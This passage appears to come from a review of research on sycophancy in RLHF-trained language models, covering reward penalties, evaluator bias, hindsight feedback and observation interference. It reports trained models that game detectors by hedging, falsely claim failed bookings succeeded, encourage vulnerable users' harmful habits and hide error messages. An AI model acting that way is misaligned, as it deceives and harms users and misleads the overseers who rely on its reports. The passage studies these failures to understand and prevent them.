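If m1 is not greater than m0, training doesn't raise agreement and the penalty is zero (Theorem 6). When each group has a constant reward, m1/m0 is e^(βΔ), so the penalty λ equals the tilt Δ. With β = 1 and a tilt of 0.8, subtracting 0.8 from the reward for agreeing answers gives both groups the same reward, and agreement stays at 20% instead of rising to 36%. The policy still learns to give better-written answers, both when it corrects and when it agrees.

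When rewards vary within the groups, the right penalty depends on β. In the example with the tactful corrections, it is close to 0.5 for very weak optimisation, 0.37 at β = 0.1, and zero when β is above 0.3, where training lowers agreement even without a penalty.

The correction also preserves the base policy's existing sycophancy. If a model agrees with false beliefs 60% of the time after instruction tuning, the corrected model does too. Developers can reduce agreement further with a larger penalty. In the constant-reward example with β = 1, lowering agreement from 20% to 5% requires a penalty of 2.36 instead of 0.8. The resulting policy is no longer the closest policy to ordinary training that meets the original condition.

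A separate penalty for each prompt would require many sampled answers per prompt and might not carry over to new prompts. Shapira and colleagues therefore also derive a single penalty that keeps agreement from rising on average across all prompts that convey a false belief. Suppose there are two such prompts, each with a base rate of 50%, and β is 1. If the tilts are 0.8 and 0, the single penalty is 0.4. Agreement rises to 60% on the first prompt and falls to 40% on the second, so sycophancy can get worse on some prompts even when the average doesn't change.

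### Tests of penalties

Before this theory existed, Papadatos and Freedman tried subtracting a sycophancy score from the reward in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* (2024). The score came from a linear probe, a simple classifier applied to the reward model's internal activity while it evaluates an answer. They scaled the penalty so that it varied about three quarters as much as the original reward across answers to the same request.

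They then asked a language model for feedback on each of 300 poems three times, with the user saying they liked the poem, saying they disliked it, or giving no opinion. GPT-4 judged whether the feedback with each stated opinion was more positive than the feedback without one. With best-of-N sampling of up to 32 answers, selecting for the original reward from a model called UltraRM made the feedback depend more on the user's opinion, while selecting for the penalised reward made it depend less.

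By contrast, selecting for the original reward of a second reward model, Starling-RM, reduced sycophancy even without the penalty, and the penalty reduced it further. This is consistent with the theory, since some reward models may favour independent feedback. Papadatos and Freedman suggest that Starling-RM may have avoided human bias because its training comparisons were synthetic, or that it was too small to learn to favour sycophancy. However, training a language model against Starling-RM with reinforcement learning slightly increased its sycophancy. The comparison covered only 100 poems, so the increase may be noise, but it is a reason not to assume that best-of-N results always predict the effect of training.

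Shapira and colleagues cite Papadatos and Freedman's work as empirical validation of a single penalty. It shows that a penalty can reduce sycophancy in a broad sense, which includes agreement with a user's liking for a poem. That liking isn't a false belief, because a poem has no correct rating. The work doesn't test the smallest correction, because Papadatos and Freedman chose the penalty's strength in a different way. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that their correction remains theoretical. They think that, with a reliable detector, agreement is fairly easy to reduce, but leave open whether the smallest correction preserves more of the benefits of preference training than cruder penalties do.

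Changing the reward in other ways also seems to move sycophancy in the expected direction. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained models with rewards that emphasised certain values in 20 runs and suppressed them in another 20, then scored sycophancy from 0 to 6. All 20 suppression runs scored below the neutral run's average of 2.61, and 19 of the 20 emphasis runs scored above it (the exception was mentorship). The confidence intervals for 38 of the 40 runs overlapped the neutral run's, so few individual differences were clear and the evidence lies in the consistency of the pattern.

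Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues (2026), in *Pressure, What Pressure?*, included an agreement penalty among five reward terms. For each question, they wrote two passages of evidence supporting opposite positions and gave the model one of them. A user then claimed authority for one position, but the model was supposed to follow its passage. The other reward terms encouraged the model to stay close to the answer it gave without the user's claim and to take a definite position on the evidence. Sycophancy fell in all five models they trained. It also fell, by up to 17 points, on a separate test where the user suggested a wrong answer without claiming authority.

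Models could get around these rewards by giving short answers that avoided taking a position, as happened in early training runs. Mohsin and colleagues responded by first fine-tuning the models on answers given without pressure and by strengthening the KL penalty. Their agreement term also penalises hedging, because a model could otherwise avoid the penalty by taking no position. Any imperfect detector can be exploited in a similar way. Shapira and colleagues note that people often imply their views and that neutrality can be hard to tell from soft endorsement, so optimising against a detector may exploit its mistakes.

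### Who knows which beliefs are false?

The correction applies only to prompts where the user's belief is false, so somebody has to identify those prompts. A perfect detector of agreement wouldn't be enough, because telling sycophantic from genuine agreement, as Vennemeyer and colleagues define them, requires knowing the correct answer. The evaluator often doesn't know it. A developer who knew the correct answer for every prompt could reward it directly and would hardly need a penalty on agreement.

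Penalising agreement on every prompt would avoid the problem but can do more harm than good. Suppose users are right in 900 of 1,000 conversations, and β is 1. When they are right, the base policy agrees 80% of the time and the tilt is 1.5, so ordinary training raises agreement to 95%. When they are wrong, it raises agreement from 20% to 36%, as before. A blanket penalty of 0.8 prevents about 16 endorsements of false beliefs. It also lowers agreement with users who are right to 89%, so the model contradicts a correct belief in about 52 more conversations.

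For their sycophancy probe, Papadatos and Freedman first used opinion questions and labelled any agreement with the user as sycophantic. A probe trained on those alone would have penalised agreeing with a user who said the earth is round. They therefore added movie reviews already labelled positive or negative, and counted an answer as sycophantic only if the user and the model, Llama 2, were both wrong. They also wanted reviews that the model could classify correctly by itself, which was harder than they expected because it was usually wrong or unsure about the negative ones.

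Mohsin and colleagues avoid part of the problem by comparing the model with itself. They use its answer without social pressure as an anchor, "not a truth label", and penalise movement away from it when the user merely claims authority. This works if the model knows that muscle can't turn into fat and would say otherwise only to please the user. But if the model's unpressured answer is wrong, the same reward encourages it to keep its mistake when a user correctly objects without giving evidence. Their factual correctness term also compares the answer with the unpressured one, so it isn't an independent check. The agreement term, as they define it, applies even when the evidence supports the user, so the other terms have to outweigh it.

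Developers can instead train the model on questions with known answers, adding false beliefs to the prompts, and hope it learns to correct other false beliefs too. The 17-point reduction shows that resistance can carry over to a different kind of pressure, but not that it carries over from facts the developers could check to facts they couldn't.

How much this matters depends on why the evaluators preferred agreement. If they knew the truth about muscle and fat but chose the more agreeable reply, they could still have marked the user's belief as false, and the penalty would apply. If they shared the belief, they would have marked it as true, so the penalty would not apply.

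## Preferring agreement out of error or out of liking

Evaluators may prefer an answer that agrees with the user because they share the user's false belief, which Shapira and colleagues call self-agreement. They may also prefer it because it feels more supportive or spares the user embarrassment. Either reason could produce a positive mixed-pair bias, and training amplifies the bias in the same way whatever its cause.

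### Two explanations for one preference

A small calculation connects these explanations to Lang and colleagues' apparent return. (Neither group gives it, and the numbers are only illustrative.) Suppose the user's claim is false, a correct answer is worth 1 and a wrong answer is worth −1. The evaluator reads both answers in full but isn't sure who is right. She gives the claim a credence of c, meaning that she thinks it is true with probability c. An answer that agrees with the user then looks to her as if it is worth

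c × 1 + (1 − c) × (−1) = 2c − 1,

and an answer that corrects the user looks as if it is worth 1 − 2c. Agreement therefore looks better by 4c − 2.

At c = 0.7, the agreeing answer's advantage is 0.8. If α is 1, she chooses that answer 69% of the time, which gives the same tilt of 0.8 that raised agreement from 20% to 36% in the earlier example. This rise in agreement is deceptive inflation, because she overestimates an agreeing answer by 1.4 (it is worth −1 but looks like 0.4) and doesn't overestimate a correcting answer (it is worth 1 but looks like −0.4). The rise increases the apparent return by about 0.1 and reduces the true return by about 0.3.

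Now suppose she also has a taste for agreement, a, which is the extra value she places on an answer that agrees with the user, whether or not it is right. The advantage becomes

4c − 2 + a.

An evaluator who has no idea whether the claim is true (c = 0.5) and has a taste of 0.8 also favours agreement by 0.8. So does one who knows the claim is false (c = 0) and has a taste of 2.8. All three make the same choices, so collecting more comparisons on this prompt would measure the total more precisely but wouldn't show how much of it comes from each term. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) states the general problem that preference labels record which response someone preferred but not why.

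The choices may also have other causes. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) considers evaluators under sustained strain at work, whose emotional state may change what they reward, whether or not an answer endorses a user's belief. Strain might also make evaluators less careful, which would lower α. Someone with a credence of 0.9, no liking for agreement and an α of 0.5 would again choose agreement 69% of the time.

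Whether liking counts as deception depends on what we include in the true return. If the evaluator knows the claim is false and her taste for agreement is one of her real values, she makes no mistake. An agreeing answer is worth −1 + 2.8 = 1.8 to her and a correcting answer is worth 1, so training gives her what she wants. The harm falls on the user, who keeps his false belief. If she would disown the taste on reflection, the agreeing answer is worth only −1, she overestimates it by 2.8, and the result is deceptive inflation again.

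### Why the cause matters

The best remedy depends on the cause. The table gives the share of comparisons in which each of the three evaluators chooses agreement when α = 1.

| What changes | Leans towards the claim (c = 0.7, a = 0) | Unsure and likes agreement (c = 0.5, a = 0.8) | Knows it is false and likes agreement (c = 0, a = 2.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 69% | 69% | 69% |
| She learns that the claim is false | 12% | 23% | 69% |
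| She sets her liking aside | 69% | 50% | 12% |

Better information solves the first evaluator's problem but doesn't affect the third. Developers would have to give the third evaluator different instructions or replace her. Better information and new instructions each help the second evaluator, but new instructions alone only make her choose at random, because she still doesn't know the answer.

Developers could try these changes on some evaluators to find out which kind they have. They could also have evaluators judge replies to a second user who says, correctly, that muscle can't turn into fat. Agreeing with this user has an advantage of 2 − 4c + a. The evaluator who leans towards the false claim disfavours agreement by 0.8, while the one who is unsure but likes agreement favours it by 0.8 again.

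This second test assumes that the evaluator's credence doesn't depend on who is asking. If she treats a user's opinion as evidence, her credence in the false claim might be 0.7 after the first message and 0.3 after the second. She would then favour agreement by 0.8 both times, even if she had no liking for agreement itself. To rule this out, developers would have to ask her what she believes.

### Early evidence from evaluators and reward models

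*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, by researchers mostly at Anthropic, is the best-known study of these preferences. It starts by showing that five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta behaved sycophantically. When a user questioned a correct answer, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, the accuracy of Llama 2 fell by up to 27%. Assistants that could name the author of a famous poem often analysed it as another poet's work if the user had misattributed it.

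The researchers then looked for the cause in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public set of human comparisons. For 15,000 pairs of answers, GPT-4 recorded whether the first answer had more, less or the same amount of each of the 23 features mentioned earlier than the second. A logistic regression then predicted the evaluators' choices from these differences. It has the same form as the Bradley-Terry formula, with a weighted sum of the feature differences in place of the difference in return. The regression correctly predicted 71.3% of the choices not used to fit it, about as many as a reward model with 52 billion parameters trained on the same data.

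No single feature changed the chance that evaluators preferred an answer by more than about 6 percentage points. A rise from 50% to 56% corresponds to a tilt of 0.24, which could come from a credence of 0.56 with no taste for agreement, or from a credence of 0.5 with a taste of 0.24. Matching the user's beliefs remained one of the most predictive features when the researchers varied the analysis, though it wasn't always the most predictive.

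Shapira and colleagues cite this result as consistent with liking, because the regression controls for truthfulness. But the truthfulness ratings came from GPT-4, and the evaluators may have disagreed with them. An evaluator who shared a user's misconception would pick the answer that agreed with the user because she thought it was true, and her choice would still count in the regression as an effect of matching the user's beliefs.

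A separate experiment provides better evidence about error. The researchers collected 266 misconceptions, such as the belief that the sun looks yellow from space, and sorted them into eight levels of difficulty by the probability Claude 2 assigned to their being true. For each one, they prepared a short correction without reasons, a correction with an explanation, and an answer that agreed with the user. To make the agreeing answer persuasive, they generated 4,096 candidates and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. The agreeing answer about the sun claimed that NASA's cameras have filters that make it look white.

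Five crowdworkers compared each agreeing answer with the fuller correction. They had no internet access and were not the users who held the misconceptions. They tended to prefer the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder. This pattern suggests error, because a harder misconception should make an evaluator more inclined to believe the false claim, but there is no obvious reason it should make her more eager to please a stranger. The researchers didn't measure what the crowdworkers believed, so the results don't rule out some taste for agreement as well, but they suggest that any such taste was too weak to outweigh the facts when the facts were fairly clear.

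The researchers gave the same kinds of answers to the reward model used in training Claude 2. It scored the agreeing answer higher than the short correction 95% of the time. This probably overstates how much it favors agreement, because one of the short corrections read only "Actually, that doesn't seem right to me", while the agreeing answer offered an explanation. The reward model usually scored the fuller correction higher than the agreeing answer, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored the agreeing answer higher 45% of the time.

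Optimising against this reward model had mixed effects. Using it to select the best of up to 32 answers from a version of Claude 1.3 trained only to be helpful reduced both agreement with users' wrong answers and repetition of wrong poets' names. During the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2, however, the model became more likely to repeat wrong names and to adjust its feedback to a user's stated liking for a text. The model was already sycophantic when this stage began, so earlier stages must have contributed.

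The researchers also built a less sycophantic version of the reward model by inserting a short exchange in which the user asked for truthful answers and the assistant agreed to give them. Selecting answers with this version consistently led to less sycophancy. The inserted exchange contained no facts, so the original reward model must have had some information about truth that it wasn't fully using. In the calculation's terms, the request seems to have reduced a and left c unchanged.

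In another test, the researchers prompted a model to be sycophantic and used a reward model to select the best of 4,096 answers for each misconception. On the hardest misconceptions, the selected answer was sycophantic 75% of the time with the original reward model and about 25% of the time with a hypothetical one that always preferred the truth. Across all the misconceptions, the request for truthfulness closed only a small part of the gap. Most of the rest could reflect missing knowledge, although the request may have removed only some of the reward model's preference for agreement.

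### Workers who guess what the manager thinks

Error alone can be enough to make people conform. In the economic model of *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (Prendergast, 1993), workers whose pay depends on a supervisor's subjective judgement have an incentive to agree with the supervisor. The blog post *Why Yes Men* summarises the basic set-up. A boss needs to estimate some number, such as the best value for a design parameter. An employee can measure it, more accurately the harder he works. The boss also has her own, less accurate estimate. If nobody will ever learn more about the number, she has to reward him according to how close his report is to her estimate.

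This gives him a reason to work, because a better measurement is closer to the truth and therefore, on average, closer to her estimate. But if he has some idea of what she thinks, he can do better by using it. Suppose his measurement is 10, with an error variance of 1, and her estimate has an error variance of 4. He hears a rumour that her estimate is 14, and the rumour also has an error variance of 4. If he knows nothing else and the errors are independent and normally distributed, his best guess at the true number is 10.4, which gives the rumour a weight of 1/9. His best guess at her estimate is 12.2, which gives it a weight of 5/9. If his pay falls with the square of the distance between his report and her estimate, he should report 12.2.

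Even if the boss isn't vain and wants an accurate report, the payment she uses to make the employee work also gives him a reason to tell her what she already thinks. Prendergast concludes that a firm may do better to give up performance pay altogether to keep its workers honest. The incentive to conform causes inefficiency even if workers don't mind risk, and it probably leads firms to centralise more of their decisions.

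Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000) dispute the trade-off in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*. They show that a firm can design "integrity contracts" under which the worker both makes the effort and reports truthfully. The incentive to conform therefore comes from the simpler scheme that pays for closeness to the manager's opinion, not from the manager's imperfect knowledge alone.

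RLHF resembles that simpler scheme because it also rewards a system for matching what its judges think. A user who writes that muscle can turn into fat provides the equivalent of the rumour, and the rumour is accurate if that user also rates the answer. *Yes-Men in Tournaments* (Nyman and Cummins) models employees competing for promotion, which is even closer to RLHF when judges choose between two answers. The employees become yes-men when the supervisor's prior opinion is strong and little further information arrives. This suggests that sycophancy in RLHF should be worst on claims that evaluators feel sure about and never check.

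The employee, though, knows his own measurement and deliberately departs from it, whereas a language model can learn to agree by trial and error, without representing the truth or guessing what anyone thinks. Pay in Prendergast's model also has to compensate the worker for his effort, while developers use rewards to show a language model which answers they want. Finally, the boss's error in the example is random, so averaging the opinions of many bosses would remove most of it, but evaluators often share a misconception, which averaging doesn't remove.

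### Evaluators who wrote the prompt

If self-agreement contributes much to the bias, the bias should depend on who rates the answers. People who state a misconception in a prompt usually believe it, but a stranger who rates the answers may not. Shapira and colleagues therefore conjecture that RLHF produces more sycophantic rewards and policies when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, which they call author-coupled labelling.

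Suppose 30% of people give a misconception a credence of 0.9, everyone else gives it 0.1, and nobody likes agreement for its own sake. Raters who state the misconception choose agreement 83% of the time, a tilt of 1.6. Randomly chosen strangers rating the same answers choose agreement only 37% of the time, a tilt of −0.54. With a β of 1, training would raise agreement from a base rate of 20% to 55% in the first case and lower it to 13% in the second.

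Using strangers helps less when the misconception is common. If 70% of people held it, strangers would choose agreement 63% of the time, and training would still increase sycophancy. The experiment with crowdworkers described above used strangers without access to reference material, so it shows how well independent evaluators recognise the truth, but not how much worse the people who wrote the prompts would have done.

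Bhattacharjee and colleagues provide some indirect evidence, because their three data sets came from evaluators in different roles. On Chatbot Arena, real users vote on pairs of answers, usually from two different models. For HH-RLHF, crowdworkers chose the more helpful answer as if they had written the request. Community Alignment recruited annotators in five countries to study differences in values. The table shows the margin in favour of the more agreeable answer, in percentage points.

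| User's claim | Chatbot Arena | HH-RLHF | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, about facts | +14.2 | +14.5 | +4.1 |
| Contested, about morals or relationships | +19.6 | +14.7 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, about morals or relationships | +23.4 | +3.4 | −2.3 |

Chatbot Arena's users and HH-RLHF's crowdworkers had almost the same preference for agreement with valid factual claims, but the users had a much stronger preference than the crowdworkers for agreement with invalid claims about morals or relationships. The conjecture predicts a difference in this direction if the users were mostly voting on answers to their own prompts.

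The evidence is weak because the data sets also differ in their prompts, answers and instructions. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that Chatbot Arena's voters may choose what they personally like, while Community Alignment's annotators may pay more attention to values. A language model also decided which claims were invalid, and for moral claims that judgement can't rest on facts alone.

The effect of a claim's importance also differed between datasets. From low-stakes to high-stakes claims, the overall margin rose from 7.8 to 16.3 points in Chatbot Arena, fell from 12.5 to 2.9 in HH-RLHF, and barely changed in Community Alignment. Perhaps people with a real problem want reassurance, while crowdworkers imagining one don't. But Bhattacharjee and colleagues didn't assign the stakes at random, so high-stakes prompts may have differed from the others in many ways.

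Even a clear difference between prompt writers and strangers wouldn't establish that self-agreement was the cause, because people may also enjoy being agreed with more than seeing others agreed with. A better test would have three groups rate the same answers: the prompt writers, strangers who share their misconception, and strangers who don't. If self-agreement causes the bias, the strangers who share the misconception should be as biased as the writers. If the writers simply enjoy hearing that they are right, only they should show a strong bias.

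### Changing what the judge values

Developers can vary a judge's liking for agreement more directly when the judge is a language model, because they can change its instructions without changing its knowledge. Bhattacharjee and colleagues used this approach in a training experiment whose rewards emphasised or suppressed certain values. Another language model wrote the grading rules from the name of each value, and its instructions didn't mention sycophancy. Its rule for social harmony still rewarded answers which "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". A judge following this rule prefers agreement without making any factual mistake.

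The researchers deliberately picked 20 values that were likely to increase sycophancy. After 1,000 training steps, models trained to emphasise these values agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of cases, compared with 36.9% for models trained to suppress them. The gap was largest for supportiveness, at 6 points. So a preference for agreement can increase sycophancy when the judge's knowledge stays the same. However, with 20 values chosen at random, the gaps went in both directions. The measure covers agreement with moral views and self-assessments as well as false beliefs.

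Shapira and colleagues argue that their analysis supports replacing some human feedback with explicit rules or oversight by models, to avoid inheriting human evaluators' biases. But language models can be more biased than people. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) compared how often people, reward models and language models acting as evaluators preferred answers altered to be more sycophantic. People preferred them about 50% of the time, reward models about as often, and the language-model evaluators roughly 75–85% of the time. If these evaluators knew at least as much as the people did, ignorance can't explain the difference.

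*From Constitutions to Control* proposes basing rewards on a rubric with separate items, so that developers can see how much an undesirable behaviour such as sycophancy contributes to the reward and change its weight. In the calculation above, changing the weight would amount to setting a to zero, but it wouldn't change c. The scores for sycophancy can also be wrong. The paper notes that if the grader gives the more sycophantic of two answers the lower sycophancy score, even a large penalty can favour that answer.

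## Evaluators who judge too early or can be influenced

In the models so far, evaluators see a fixed part of what happened, hold fixed beliefs about the rest and only give ratings. Real users also act on what a system tells them, learn the outcome later and sometimes change their minds. Each of these affects what training rewards.

### Ratings given before the outcome

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) study what a chatbot learns from ratings that users give before they see how its advice turns out. For example, a shopper who needs a television with 8K resolution asks a chatbot which of three to buy, but none of them has it. If the chatbot admits this, she buys nothing, whereas if it claims that one of them does, she buys that one and is pleased until she plugs it in.

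They score her real result as 0 if she buys nothing and −1 if her purchase lacks the feature she needs. If it has the feature, her score is the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price she paid. The honest answer is worth 0 and appears to be worth 0. The lie is worth −1 but appears to be worth 1 if she thinks she has found the cheapest suitable television.

Liang and colleagues define two values of a conversation, both of which take account of what the user does afterwards:

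- the **foresight value** is her average utility over the states of the world she considers possible after the conversation;
- the **hindsight value** is her average utility over states drawn from a world model that has not seen the conversation.

In either case, the chatbot's words can change what she buys, as advice is meant to. They can also change how good a given purchase is expected to be, but only in the foresight value.

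The foresight value is much like Lang and colleagues' apparent return, but it includes outcomes after the rating. In this model, unlike theirs, the user acts on her mistake. The shopper loses money because she believes the chatbot, while the dirt under the robot owner's sofa is there whatever she believes. The model therefore predicts that ratings will fall when the consequences arrive, and that collecting ratings later will change what the system learns, even if evaluators see no more of its work.

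Waiting for real consequences is slow and could hurt people, so Liang and colleagues simulate them. A simulated customer talks to the chatbot and decides what to buy, and a language model supplies the outcome. The evaluator compares the conversations only after that. The simulation may be wrong, but its errors don't depend on what the chatbot said, so the chatbot can't gain by distorting it.

The evaluator also doesn't need to see every later consequence. Suppose she sees N further steps, and each step counts for γ times as much as the one before. The steps she doesn't see can change the difference between two outcomes by at most γ^(N+1) / (1 − γ) times the range of possible rewards. If γ is 0.9 and rewards range from 0 to 1, this limit is 9 if she sees no further steps, 1.1 if she sees 20 and 0.13 if she sees 40. The result assumes that she correctly values the steps she does see.

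Liang and colleagues trained two small models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, to advise on shopping, restaurants and online courses. A larger language model, playing the customer, made all 10,000 training comparisons for each task. In the shopping task, reinforcement learning on immediate ratings brought Llama-2-7B's satisfaction score to 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, while the true value of its advice fell to −0.71. With simulated hindsight, satisfaction was 0.41 and the true value was +0.18. The true value was still +0.12 when the small model simulated the outcomes itself.

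They then tested two versions of Llama-3-8B on 200 people, who shopped for a product that had to meet an assigned requirement. The participants rated the chatbot after deciding what, if anything, to buy. Those who bought something then learned whether it met the requirement, and everyone rated the chatbot again.

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
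| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True value | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The benefit of simulated hindsight therefore carried over to people. The first row also shows that immediate ratings can mislead developers who use them to compare models, since these ratings hardly differed between a chatbot that harmed its users on average and one that helped them.

However, the participants only tested finished models, so the study does not show that human evaluators give better training feedback after seeing a simulated outcome. In a separate check, most of the 30 people preferred the same chatbot as the simulated customer in each of ten scenarios. This is encouraging, but it is compatible with a true agreement rate as low as about 74%. The task was also unusually easy to simulate, because the outcome depended on a feature listed in a table.

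Hindsight shows an evaluator the outcome of the user's choice, but not what the alternatives would have offered. In one of the paper's examples, a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. The chatbot trained with hindsight told him that only the $950 model had them, although a $770 model did too. His purchase was worth 770/950 = 0.81 instead of 1, yet someone who checked only the racks would find nothing wrong. Participants who bought nothing got no further information, so they would also not have noticed if a chatbot had wrongly talked them out of a good purchase.

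Many false beliefs never have consequences that reveal the error. A user who thinks that muscle turns into fat, for example, may never do anything that shows him he is wrong. On a test of how much answers shift with the user's preferences, Llama-3-8B scored 0.685 before training, 0.700 after training on immediate feedback and 0.667 after training with hindsight. These changes are in the expected direction but small.

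### When hiding information helps the user

If more information usually improves ratings, an assistant that hides information looks suspicious. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) examines whether an assistant with exactly the user's goals would ever hide it.

In an assistance game, a human and an assistant receive the same reward, but only the human knows what it depends on. In the partially observable version, each may also see things the other doesn't. The assistant isn't trying to earn a good rating, so if it hides information from the human, it must have another reason.

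Emmons and colleagues define an action as interfering with observations if another action would have the same effect on the world and the same immediate reward but give the human a more informative signal. One signal is more informative than another if deleting or scrambling parts of it could produce the other, but not the reverse. Discarding an error message, for example, interferes with observations.

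An assistant that best serves the user's goals will often reveal its failures, whereas training on ratings can teach an agent to hide them. Suppose a CUDA installation succeeds half the time, and the user then decides whether to run an experiment that is worth 1 if CUDA works and −2 if it doesn't. Without a log, running the experiment is worth −0.5 on average, so she shouldn't run it and gets 0. If the assistant turns on logging, she can run it only when the installation has succeeded, which is worth 0.5 on average.

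But suppose the user asks for a list of available CUDA versions, and only the assistant knows which ones will work with her other software. If the list has four versions and only one is compatible, a random choice succeeds 25% of the time. If the assistant removes the three incompatible versions, her list is less complete and she may wrongly think that the other versions are unavailable, but she always chooses one that works.

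This isn't deceptive inflation. If she doesn't know about the filtering and still expects a one-in-four chance of success, she underestimates how well the assistant has served her.

Hiding helps here because the assistant has no other way to pass on what it knows. Emmons and colleagues prove that the assistant never needs to interfere if it has no private information, or if it can send the user messages without limit or penalty. Both results assume that the user responds optimally. In practice, messages take time to read and people may misunderstand them, so filtering a list can be better than explaining it.

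Whether the filtering counts as interference also depends on what the user knows. If she knows the assistant's rule, she can infer from the short list which versions are compatible, which she couldn't do from the full list. Emmons and colleagues therefore also define interference for whole policies, where the user interprets each observation knowing the assistant's rule. They prove that there is always an optimal pair of policies without this kind of interference.

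However, the optimal pair may require the user to behave strangely. In another example, an assistant will later have to choose between two kinds of computer for a user, one with graphics processors and one without, and doesn't know which she prefers. Both computers on offer today lack graphics processors. If the assistant falsely displays one as having them, the user's choice reveals her preference. She could have revealed it without the false display by picking the first computer as a code for "graphics", but nobody would do that unprompted. If she can tell the assistant what she prefers, it no longer has this reason for the false display.

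Human error provides another reason to hide information. Suppose a user must choose between two settings for a command. The better one is worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability, and the worse one is always worth 0. A summary tells her which is better, while the full manual also tells her by how much. If she chooses by the Bradley-Terry formula with α = 1, the two documents give her on average

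summary: 4 × σ(4) = 3.93

manual: 0.5 × 1 × σ(1) + 0.5 × 7 × σ(7) = 3.86.

The summary does better because it leaves the user thinking that 4 is at stake, so she errs only 2% of the time, compared with 27% when she knows that only 1 is at stake. Emmons and colleagues explain the example by saying that a long manual is easier to misread, but their formula doesn't include how hard the text is to read. The advantage comes entirely from the assumption that she is more careless when less is at stake, and is only as realistic as that assumption.

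They also simulated a choice among five products. The user saw one attribute of each product, the assistant saw the other attribute of some of them, and the assistant could hide products from the user. When the assistant knew nothing the user didn't, every product it hid made the result worse. Hiding products became more beneficial as the assistant knew more. When the user chose almost at random, the best assistant hid four of the five products and so made the choice for her.

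An auditor who catches an agent suppressing output therefore can't conclude from this alone that its goals differ from the user's. The auditor would need to know whether the suppression helped the user make better decisions or only led to better ratings. One test would be to give the agent an easy way to report what it knows. If it still discards error messages without reporting the failures, the innocent explanation becomes less plausible. That explanation remains possible, because the user may make mistakes and the theorem guarantees only that at least one optimal policy doesn't interfere.

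### Users who reward harmful replies

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, study systems trained on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from their users. They simulated the users, mostly with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and trained another copy of the same model on the best-rated and worst-rated conversations. They repeated this for several rounds, collecting new conversations each time.

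The simulations covered four kinds of conversation. Users discussed problems such as addiction, asked for help with a booking but couldn't see that the booking tool had failed, sought advice on whether to try something harmful, or asked political questions. The model had safety training and at first behaved well in most cases, but within a few rounds it learned to encourage addictions, claim that failed bookings had succeeded, leave out the risks of harmful choices and agree with extreme political views.

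In these first tests, all users rewarded such replies. Williams and colleagues considered this unrealistic for the conversations about personal problems, so they divided those users into two groups. Some had profiles suggesting that they were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, and they rewarded it for encouraging their harmful habits. The others had profiles suggesting independence and gave more sensible feedback. Even when only 2% of users were in the gullible group, the model learned to encourage that group's harmful habits and to give everyone else appropriate advice.

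The reweighting formula helps explain why such a small group is enough. Suppose the base policy encourages a harmful habit in 1% of its replies. Encouragement gets a reward 2 higher than good advice from gullible users and 2 lower from the others, and β is 2. Training multiplies the odds of encouragement by e^4, or about 55, for gullible users and divides them by 55 for the rest. The rate rises to 36% in the first group and falls to 0.02% in the second. If 2% of users are gullible, the overall rate falls from 1% to 0.7%, so a developer who looked only at the average would think training had made the model safer.

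The calculation for members of the group doesn't depend on the group's size, but in practice a small group still has to supply enough conversations for the model to learn from. The model must also be able to identify the group's members. If it had to treat everyone alike, the average reward for encouragement would be −1.92, and training would almost eliminate encouragement. Williams and colleagues point out that models usually have no information about the paid evaluators who will judge them, so this kind of targeting is mainly a risk of training on users' own feedback.

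On standard benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity, the model trained with 2% gullible users scored the same as before training. Adding ordinary safety data to the training mix improved benchmark scores but hardly reduced the harmful behaviour, even when it made up 75% of the data.

Williams and colleagues also used another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking task, this could stop the trained model from lying about failed bookings, but the model then learned to discourage people from booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. Hindsight feedback might miss this too, because someone who decides not to book never finds out that the booking tool was broken.

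The gullible users' tendencies were fixed, so targeting them exploits an existing weakness. An evaluator model that allows different people to reward different things could predict this targeting. In the booking and advice conversations, the model's reply also changes what the user decides to do, and that decision affects the rating. Williams and colleagues call all of these behaviors "feedback gaming" and reserve "tampering" for deeper and more lasting changes to a person's values or preferences.

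This is an early result from small models, though the researchers found similar behaviour in Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters. No real person took part, and a language model told to play a gullible user may reward things that few gullible people would. Later studies have tested real users' preferences. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) cites experiments by Rathje and colleagues in which people rated sycophantic replies as higher in quality and were more willing to use the models again. It also cites work by Cheng and colleagues in which people trusted sycophantic models more, although these models made them less willing to repair conflicts with others. These results support the assumption that users reward sycophantic replies, but they don't show that training on real users' ratings produces targeting.

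### Rational users and agreeable evidence

Batista and Griffiths show that a user can become surer of a false belief without enjoying agreement or reasoning badly. In their model, a user assigns different probabilities to several hypotheses, picks one according to those probabilities and states it to a chatbot. An unbiased chatbot replies with evidence drawn from the real world, while a sycophantic one replies with evidence drawn as if the stated hypothesis were true. The user updates by Bayes' rule, assuming the evidence is unbiased.

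Suppose he gives a false claim a credence of 0.3, and each piece of evidence points to the right answer 60% of the time. The sycophantic chatbot produces evidence for the claim with probability 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.46. If he sees such evidence, his credence rises to 0.39, and otherwise it falls to 0.22. His average credence is then 0.46 × 0.39 + 0.54 × 0.22 = 0.30, the same as his starting credence. With an unbiased chatbot, the average would fall to 0.29 and keep falling with further evidence.

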